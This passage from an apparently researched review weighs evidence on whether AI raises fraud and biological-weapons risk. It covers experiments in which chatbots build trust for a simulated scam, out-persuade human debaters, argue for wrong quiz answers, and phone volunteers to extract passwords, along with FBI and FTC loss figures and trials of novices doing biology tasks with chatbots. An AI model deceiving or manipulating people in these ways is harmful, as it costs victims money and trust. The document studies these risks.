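No money was involved either, and installing a free app is a very small favour after a week of friendly conversation. In a real scam, senior staff take over before the victim pays, so the experiment is best read as a test of the trust-building stage. The AI's performance at that stage was fairly impressive. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted a casual apology. A few suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22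 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, though some participants may have half-noticed earlier and not cared much.

### Persuasion and real money

Studies of persuasion are much larger and compare AI with more skilled people, but their subject is further from fraud. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

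| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even then, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

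The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the claims didn't need to be true. When more of a partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

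This limits what a scammer can gain. A chatbot posing as a lonely beautician can't answer every message instantly with 300 words of facts without revealing that it's a chatbot. Gressel's AI therefore wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited minutes before replying. But a tie with coached debaters is still a strong result. At human speed, the debating AI shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as ordinary online workers did, and most scam workers presumably have more in common with online workers than with world champion debaters. A fake investment adviser or customer service agent might not need to hide that it's an AI, since people expect those to be knowledgeable chatbots.

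In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, or to an AI that chatted about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person and Claude by 21.3p, more than three times as much. Claude clearly raised more than the canvassers, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

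The AI's lead came partly from persuading more people to donate (6 percentage points more than the canvassers) and partly from getting donors to give more (about 13p more each). In the formula for fraud losses, these would correspond to the success rate and the loss per success. An experiment that counted only how many people donated would have missed the increase in donation size.

The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they may also have been at a disadvantage because the experiment made them type. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while the other person was replying. Hackenburg and colleagues needed these rules to keep out AI-written answers, but a scam worker who could copy from a script would be faster.

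AI has a smaller advantage when it writes a single message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), about 1,300 people in two experiments read short charity appeals in the style of social media posts and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised significantly more than posts by humans, but the difference was small, as it was for generic phishing emails. A 280-character post has no room for dozens of claims, and its writer can't answer objections. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped in one experiment, and in the other, posts tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse.

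The central feature of fraud is that the victim ends up worse off for believing a lie. Experiments on donations and policy opinions leave this out, but *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The study recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to persuade the quiz takers by live chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also acted as a persuader. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses. Claude got more people to follow its advice than the humans did, whether the advice was true or false, and its false advice lowered quiz takers' scores and earnings.

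The quiz takers even knew that their partner might be unhelpful. But a wrong answer about who first swam the English Channel matters little, and most people have no strong view on it. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so the result is probably closer to Hackenburg's first comparison than to the one with debaters.

All of this persuasion took an afternoon or less, and its effects faded. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Fading matters less to a scammer than to a political campaign, because the victim has to stay convinced only until the money is gone. A scammer who takes repeated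 payments over months would have to keep persuading the victim, but could use a chatbot to send messages every day.

### Cloned voices and automated calls

Phone scams raise two separate questions: whether people can tell that a voice is artificial, and whether they mistake a clone for the person it imitates. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a recording was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

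Other studies of detection have had varied results. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. A review of studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts most results between 60% and 80%, though one group of university students averaged 42%. Some of the variation comes from the age and quality of the software, and results from a few years ago mostly apply to older voices that scammers no longer have to use.

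Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 listeners clips that sound like the start of a scam call, such as a warning from a bank. The listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they heard differences but drew the wrong conclusions. Many took pauses, "ums" and emotion as signs of a real person, but the AI's script included the same pauses and "ums". All 16 clips came from two AI voices and two human speakers, so one convincing AI voice and one wooden human could account for much of the result. The AI voices were also stock voices that didn't imitate anybody.

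Listening tests probably make people more suspicious than they would be on the phone, because participants know that some of the voices are fake. A frightened parent who gets a call from a crying "daughter" isn't thinking about audio quality, but does know the daughter's voice very well and can ask a question that only she could answer. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often a cloned voice would fool someone with those advantages.

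Only an experiment with live calls can show whether people do what the caller asks. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built a system that phoned people and held a conversation without a human operator. Vishing is phishing by voice. They paid 240 volunteers to each play the secretary of an invented company and answer three calls. In two of the calls, the system asked for harmless information, and in the other it asked for something secret, such as the secretary's password. The volunteers didn't know that the callers were automated.

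In all, 52% gave up the secret, but the rate depended heavily on their instructions. It was 77% among those told only to be professional, and 33% among those told that scammers had already targeted the company by phone and that employees had a duty to protect its information.

The 33% rate after an explicit warning is less alarming than it sounds, because the secrets were fictitious and the volunteers were paid to play a helpful secretary. Some may have thought that handing over the password was part of the role. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI is better at this than a person. It does show that software from 2024 could get some people to reveal secrets, even though it tended to interrupt them while they were spelling out a password. The software used stock voices, so the experiment provides little evidence about cloned ones.

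Longer calls succeeded slightly less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a long conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. An equally plausible explanation is that calls with reluctant people last longer.

### What carries over to theft

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a £10 bonus by being persuaded, because no ethics board would let researchers take somebody's savings. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes sending AI-written phishing emails to the people they target as ethically too problematic, so it measured how suspicious the emails looked to participants instead of counting clicks. High stakes should make people more careful with humans and AI alike, which would lower both success rates. The effect on the ratio between the two is harder to predict. If targets of large frauds usually stop to ask a relative or search for the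 company's name, the quality of the conversation may matter less than whether the fake company passes the check.

Save the Children would easily hold up if a donor checked whether it was real. The AI only had to describe a real charity well, and many people already feel they ought to give to it. A scammer has to make people want to invest and also convince them that a fake investment exists. The quiz experiment suggests that lying itself isn't much of a handicap for AI, but those lies were about things nobody had any reason to check.

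Most of the experiments also began after the hardest part of a scam, which is getting a stranger to reply. Most people who get a message from a stranger never do, but Hackenburg's participants were being paid to spend about a quarter of an hour in conversation, and Gressel's had agreed to talk every day. Czybik's experiment is the exception, since the employees hadn't agreed to take part and could ignore the email. The gain from AI tailoring in that experiment was a factor of 1.8.

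The experiments measure what happens to typical people, but mass fraud depends on unusual ones, and the same improvement in persuasion can affect the two very differently. Suppose that willingness to pay a scammer follows a bell curve and that people above some cut-off pay. If half of people pay, an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations raises the share from 50% to 58%, a *U* of about 1.2. If only 1% pay, the same improvement raises the share to about 1.7%, a *U* of 1.7. A modest effect on volunteers could therefore mean a larger proportional effect on fraud. This depends on the bell curve, though. If the 1% are people who would believe almost anybody, they would pay anyway, and a more persuasive scammer has to win over much more sceptical people to gain anything.

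The experiments also mostly compare AI with people who have no AI. That was a sensible baseline for a scam worker in 2022, but the gangs in Gressel's later interviews already used ChatGPT every day. Workers who send victims its suggested replies can be much of the way to a chatbot's charm, though they reply more slowly and less attentively. For these gangs, replacing workers with a chatbot would probably raise the success rate by less than the gap between 18% and 46%, because the workers already get some of that gain from ChatGPT.

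## What crime figures and police reports show

If AI makes scams cheaper and more convincing, criminals should be stealing more money than they otherwise would. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the bureau's website for reporting online crime. People reported losing $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for about 85% of the money.

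For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. The 22,364 such complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints, and their $893 million in losses made up 4.3% of all losses.

### Complaints that mention AI

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
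| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, or takes over their email account, to get a company to send money. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. These calls are among the best-known AI crimes, but they make up only about 0.6% of the AI-related losses.

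The shares are approximate because the FBI's full breakdown by type adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and $799 million of the $893 million. Its breakdown of all complaints also lists no type for about a quarter of them.

The average loss in a complaint that mentions AI was about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference is because investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes, makes up a larger part of AI-related losses. Among investment complaints, those that mention AI averaged $145,000 and the others $117,000. AI may have helped scammers take more, or the gangs that use deepfakes of celebrities may be bigger and better organised anyway.

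### Too low or too high

Victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. In Gressel and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the participants who suspected their chat partner was an AI talked themselves out of it. A man who lost money to Date Bait would probably have reported a dating scam without knowing that the receptionist was a chatbot. A victim would be even less likely to know that a human scammer had used ChatGPT to translate messages. Victims are more likely to notice a fake celebrity video, and people who reported AI-enabled fraud to the City of London Police commonly described such videos.

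The FBI also thinks its count is too low. Losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from those two figures, because the gap would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the other cases.

The count could also be too high, because it includes any complaint that mentions AI. It might include someone who lost money on a fake trading platform that advertised "AI-powered" returns, even if the scammers never used AI. It might also include someone who wrongly assumed that a chatbot wrote a polished scam message. Errors of the first kind matter most for investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses.

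Age may affect whether people mention AI in their complaints. It came up in 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Younger people may be better at recognising AI, but they also suffer different crimes, especially extortion over sexual images, which AI can fake.

The two errors can be combined in a formula:

true AI share = share mentioning AI × (fraction of mentions that are correct / fraction of AI-assisted cases that mention it)

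If half the mentions of AI are correct and one in ten AI-assisted cases mentions it, the true share of losses is about 21% instead of 4.3%. If half the mentions are correct and half the AI-assisted cases mention AI, the errors cancel out and the share stays at 4.3%. If 90% of mentions are correct but only one in 20 AI-assisted cases mentions AI, the share is about 77%. Without good estimates of both fractions, the FBI's figure is very weak evidence of how common AI is in fraud.

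Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud wouldn't measure the harm AI adds, because many of those scams would have made money anyway. For example, if AI played some part in half of all losses and made those losses 10% larger than they would have been, it would have added about 4.5% of the total, or $950 million. The similarity to the FBI's $893 million is a coincidence.

### Adjusting for crimes nobody reports

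The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, also collects fraud reports. Consumers sent it 3 million in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. In 2024 they sent 2.6 million, with losses of more than $12 billion. The FTC's figures include offline fraud, while the FBI's include crimes against businesses. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because some victims report to both agencies. The FTC also draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

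Both agencies miss most fraud because most victims never report it. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that Americans lost $148 billion in 2025, but this figure is calculated from the FBI's total rather than measured independently. The group multiplies that total by about seven because only 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey of 51,200 adults had reported the crime to the authorities. Its $6.3 billion estimate for "AI-enabled" fraud is likewise 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million, so it has the same problems as the FBI's count.

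The method assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones. The federation admits that people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it, which could make the estimate much too high. Suppose that 90 of 100 victims lose $1,000 each and 10 lose $50,000 each. If 10% of the first group and half of the second report their losses, there are 14 reports, which matches the 14% in the survey. Those reports cover $259,000 of the $590,000 lost, so the correct multiplier is about 2.3. Applied to the FBI's total, it would give $48 billion instead of $148 billion.

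The reporting rate is uncertain too. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of Americans who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. The FTC has used a rate of 2.6% for reports to government agencies. Dividing the FBI's total by these rates gives $80 billion and $800 billion, though the surveys asked about somewhat different crimes and authorities.

The FTC's estimates of fraud losses depend heavily on how it adjusts for unreported fraud. Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. For all ages, the FTC's upper estimate rose from $137.4 billion in 2022 to $195.9 billion in 2024. Each figure is 15 to 16 times the losses consumers reported that year, so the estimate rose mainly because reported losses did,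 and it adds almost no evidence about the trend.

### Why surveys and complaints can disagree

A change in the share of victims who report fraud affects the number of police reports but not the results of victimisation surveys. Lukosiute and colleagues cite an estimate from Britain's National Crime Agency that victims report about 14% of these crimes. If a publicity campaign raised that to 17%, police reports would rise by 21% even if fraud did not increase.

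Surveys are much worse at measuring rare, enormous losses. In 2025, 18,589 people told the FBI they had lost more than $100,000 in crimes involving cryptocurrency, or roughly one American adult in 14,000. If only one such victim in seven reports, the true figure is about one in 2,000, and a survey of 10,000 adults would include about five of them. By chance it might include two or eight, which could greatly change its estimate of total losses. A survey could therefore be right that the number of victims held steady in a year when reported losses rose sharply.

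A survey that asks about a fixed list of crimes can also miss new ones. For individuals' losses, Lukosiute and colleagues use a 2020 survey that covered six crimes, including overpayment scams and sellers who never deliver the goods. They estimate that these six made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 but only 14% in 2024, as cryptocurrency and investment scams grew.

In England and Wales, the rise in fraud's share of surveyed crime from 31% to 45% could partly reflect a fall in other crime. For example, if there were 31 frauds and 69 other crimes, and the other crimes fell to 38 while the number of frauds stayed the same, fraud's share would rise to 45%.

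### Whether losses changed course after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any effect on yearly losses should begin in 2023. The FBI's figures show no obvious break:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
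| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

After ChatGPT's release, losses grew more slowly in percentage terms but slightly faster in dollars, by about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3.1 billion before. The 2025 total was about $19 billion below the roughly $40 billion projected from the earlier percentage growth, but about $1.4 billion above the roughly $19.5 billion projected from the earlier dollar growth. The earlier growth covers only two years, both during the pandemic, so it is a poor basis for choosing between these trends.

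Most of the growth has come from larger losses per complaint. Complaints rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, from 791,790 to just over a million, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. This fits better with a shift towards long investment scams, in which AI may also help, than with AI mainly producing far more attempts of the same kind. The average can mislead, though, because most complaints involve no loss. In 2024, only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a loss, and those losses averaged about $65,000.

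Losses reported to the FTC have also grown about fivefold since 2020, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. This agreement makes the overall rise more credible but doesn't show what caused it.

Between 2023 and 2025, losses did not consistently grow most in the crimes where AI should help most. They rose by 89% in investment fraud and 131% in fake technical support, and they doubled in government impersonation. Romance and confidence fraud, which relies heavily on conversation, rose by 42%, less than credit card and cheque fraud, which rose by 63%. Business email compromise rose by 3%, even though it depends on convincing messages and sometimes on imitated voices.

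These differences don't closely match the effects expected from AI, but the categories are too crude to rule out a large effect. The FBI gives each complaint only one type, so a romance scam that ends in a fake investment may count as investment fraud. Companies may also have got better at checking payment requests while criminals got better at writing them.

The phishing figures are odder. Complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Phishers surely targeted older people before 2024 too, so at least part of the change probably comes from how people filed complaints or how the FBI recorded them. It would therefore be unwise to attribute the elevenfold rise in losses to AI.

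The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports about 48% fewer complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021, when there were about five million. AI callers have evidently not caused a surge in complaints. However, these complaints include ones about ordinary telemarketing, and a few convincing scam calls can do more harm than thousands of annoying ones.

### Cryptocurrency, bank transfers and scam compounds

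Cryptocurrency makes it easier to cash out stolen money, so it is a rival explanation for the rise in losses, but it can't explain all of the latest rise. Losses involving cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion, or 54%, of those reported to the FBI in 2025. They grew by 22% that year, while all other losses together grew by about 31%.

Bank transfers accounted for the largest losses in the FTC's data for 2025, ahead of cryptocurrency, according to the Spokesman-Review. The speed of a payment affects how much of the money a bank can recover. The FBI describes home buyers who wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email from someone posing as their lawyers. When the FBI got the bank to freeze the account, all the money was still there. With an instant payment, a thief can move the money on within minutes. Instant payments could therefore raise losses even if scammers' emails never improved.

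Scam compounds may be a bigger cause than either. Investment scams using cryptocurrency cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, about 35% of all the losses in the FBI's report. According to the FBI, organised criminals in South-East Asia run most of these scams with trafficked workers. If those gangs doubled their workforce, they could steal far more without AI.

These causes are hard to separate because they occur together. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described compounds that used both cryptocurrency and ChatGPT. In the FBI's figures, between 74% and 83% of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency (two of its tables disagree). A gang might take on 100 more workers, give them all chatbots and have victims pay in cryptocurrency. If its takings then doubled, the complaints wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

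It would be fairer to compare similar gangs that adopted AI at different times. But police rarely know when a gang adopted AI, and the first gangs to do so may already have been the best run.

### Warnings and documented cases

Police agencies warn about criminals' use of AI more often than they measure it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has warned that AI could improve criminals' methods and make their deception more sophisticated. Lukosiute and colleagues note that law enforcement organisations have already seen AI-enabled fraud. Confirmed cases show that criminals can use AI for fraud, but not how often they do or whether the same crimes would have failed without it.

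The FBI's report mixes the two kinds of evidence. Its claim about criminals' methods is that investment scammers "often" use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. The $632 million is the total of losses in complaints that mention AI, and it doesn't show how many of those victims were talking to a chatbot.

The figures sometimes leave out the main harm. The FBI describes job applicants who fake their voices in online interviews. It recorded almost $13 million in AI-related employment losses but notes that theft doesn't usually seem to be the aim. The applicants generally want access to a company's private network, and the resulting damage may be recorded under another crime or not at all.

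AI developers have better evidence that a scam used AI, because they can see what their users typed and victims can't. OpenAI's records of Date Bait and of the fake employers, both probably run from Cambodia, prove that AI helped carry out those scams.

The developers' reports are much less useful for measuring totals. If Date Bait took $5,000 a day, which fits OpenAI's unverified estimate, it would make $1.8 million a year. About 11,000 operations of that size would match all the losses in the FBI's report, but nobody knows how many such operations exist. A developer sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish. A company that doubled its team of investigators might expose twice as many scams even if the true number hadn't changed.

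A developer's records also end before the victim pays. They may include a scammer's claims about earnings but not the bank records to confirm them, while police records often show the payment but not the scammer's use of AI. Matching the two for even a few hundred cases would be more informative than another estimate of the national total. It would show how often victims of AI-assisted scams mention AI, which is one of the two missing fractions in the formula, but not what the scammers would have earned without AI.

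### Signs to watch instead of totals

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer indirect signs because a gradual AI-driven rise is difficult to see in the totals. This is probably true even of the FBI's yearly series, which is more precise than any worldwide estimate. If AI raised losses by 20% over three years, it would add about 6% a year. Growth in the FBI's figures has varied between 21% and 64% since 2021, so an extra six percentage points would be easy to miss.

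The proposed panel of experts would follow a representative set of crimes, each weighted by the damage it does. The panel would consider AI-written code, forum discussions, changes in gangs' workforces, and data from security systems on how sophisticated attacks have become. It would also use repeated tests of what AI models can do at each step of a crime.

Some signs of AI use are more useful than others for studying fraud. AI-written code is relevant to hacking but is little help in studying romance scams, and forum discussions provide little information about the big compounds. Changes in the compounds' workforces look more promising. If gangs began recruiting fewer people to chat with victims while contacting as many targets as before, that would be fairly strong evidence that software had taken over some of the work. Researchers would have to rule out police raids as the cause, and they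 would miss gangs that kept all their workers and used AI to reach more people.

The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI could become another sign, but so far it covers only one year. The count may well rise in 2026 even if scammers don't use AI more, because more victims will suspect that AI was involved.

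## Whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons

There are almost no biological attacks to count, so researchers have to rely on tests rather than crime figures to learn whether AI helps people towards biological weapons. These tests range from quizzes that a model takes by itself to eight weeks of work in a laboratory. The more realistic tests cost far more, so there are many quizzes, fewer studies of novices working at computers, and very few laboratory trials. Chatbots made novices much better at answering questions, but the benefit in the largest laboratory trial was smaller and much less certain.

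### Quizzes for the model

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except chatbots and colleagues. They scored about 22%, while Anthropic reports 58% for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The experts' score looks low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

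A high score shows that the model knows things a specialist would find useful, but not that a novice would think to ask for them, because experts wrote the questions in technical language. Quizzes are better at ruling out danger, since a model that fails even when an expert phrases the question is unlikely to be much help to a beginner. Models now score far above the experts, so the quizzes can no longer rule out danger.

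Longer automated tests give the model a whole design task. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two of these, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But nobody builds the designs to check whether they work. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can get past DNA manufacturers' safety checks, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. The automatic grader can pass a useless design and reject a valid one.

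### Novices at a computer

Trials with human participants show whether people can get the knowledge out of the model. Of the seven developers listed in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial by mid-2025. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

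Zhang's study went further, with eight sets of biology tasks, several chatbots to choose from and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having chatbots and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each.

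Accuracy, adjusted for differences between people and questions, rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with chatbots. Zhang describes this as a 4.16-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (successes divided by failures), so 4.16 is not a *U*. The ratio of the success rates is about 3.5, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.3 if accuracy without chatbots was exactly 5%.

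| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with chatbots | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

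Chatbots did not improve participants' performance on the long-form task. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper describing the method they needed, and Zhang suggests that this meant they had to read rather than search for information. If so, chatbots may help novices more with finding knowledge than with applying it. But one task is weak evidence for this, especially since the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

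Ten people did most of the study's written work, so a few who were unusually good or bad with chatbots could have shifted the results, however many questions each answered. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which a typical novice wouldn't have.

The models' safeguards didn't seem to get in the way much, since 89.6% of the participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This figure is worrying for mid-2025, but it may not apply to models with newer filters.

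### Novices in a laboratory

Only a laboratory trial can show whether a novice can turn advice into something that works. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked with a harmless virus, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had used a chatbot.

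The study mainly tested whether participants would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hardly anyone completed all three, with or without chatbots. The two groups differed most clearly in growing cells.

| Outcome | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
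| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 |

The p-value for growing cells was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among regular attenders, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from chatbots. The more common two-sided tests would give p-values roughly twice as large. The researchers also compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which made it more likely that one result would fall below 0.05 by chance. But people with chatbots also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, so a real benefit in this task seems likely.

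Chatbots also seemed to help people get further with tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the initial practice task into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this order gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that chatbots helped people advance.

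### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

The p-value for the three core tasks together was 0.759, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, a trial of this size would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that chatbots helped people finish the sequence, but so few people finished that it could have missed even a substantial benefit.

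Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, and a separate survey of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The real rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, roughly one time in four. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

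The trial was large enough to rule out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in the likelihood of finishing as an example of an uplift worth detecting. If chatbots had produced that increase, about 25 people in the chatbot group would have finished instead of four. The confidence interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, which excludes a fivefold increase for these models and these participants.

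Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) For completing the core tasks, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the same method gave 1.32 because it also used evidence from tasks in which people with chatbots did better.

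This pooled estimate is probably the best guide to what the trial found, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished. That gave them more freedom to choose a method than they had for the main comparison, which they fixed beforehand. They tried several versions of the model, though, and got broadly similar estimates.

### Why the laboratory result was smaller

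Zhang's interval for the ratio of success rates is about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both studies used models from the same period, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so the gap isn't due to one study using much newer AI.

The most obvious difference is that a chatbot can write an answer but can't do laboratory work. About 80% of Zhang's participants with chatbots got direct answers to key questions, and participants could score points by copying a good answer.

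Manual skill explains only part of the results. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without chatbots managed it. Much of the trouble with assembling DNA arose before the hands-on work began. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Newer models may well be better at this part of the work, since it involves reasoning about text and data.

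Novices may also fail to use a model's full capabilities. On Zhang's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the score of novices who could consult several models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph for analysis. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots before dividing them into groups, but that training may not have been enough.

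Using chatbots more might not help. Heavy users were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. That comparison could hide a benefit, because struggling participants probably asked more questions. But between the second week and the eighth, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because videos show how a technique should look.

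Novices also have trouble noticing when a chatbot is wrong. Zhang's participants with chatbots scored only about 45% on answers they said they were completely certain of. Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than in a quiz, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a chatbot's advice is right 90% of the time and a project has ten steps. The chatbot would score 90% on a quiz about those steps, but a novice who followed all its advice without catching any mistakes would finish only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In practice, a novice can often see that something has failed and try again, as Hong and colleagues allowed their participants to do.

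The laboratory trial may understate what a determined novice could do. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks and weren't allowed to study the techniques at home, whereas an attacker could take a year. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and most of the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

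### What developers report about newer models

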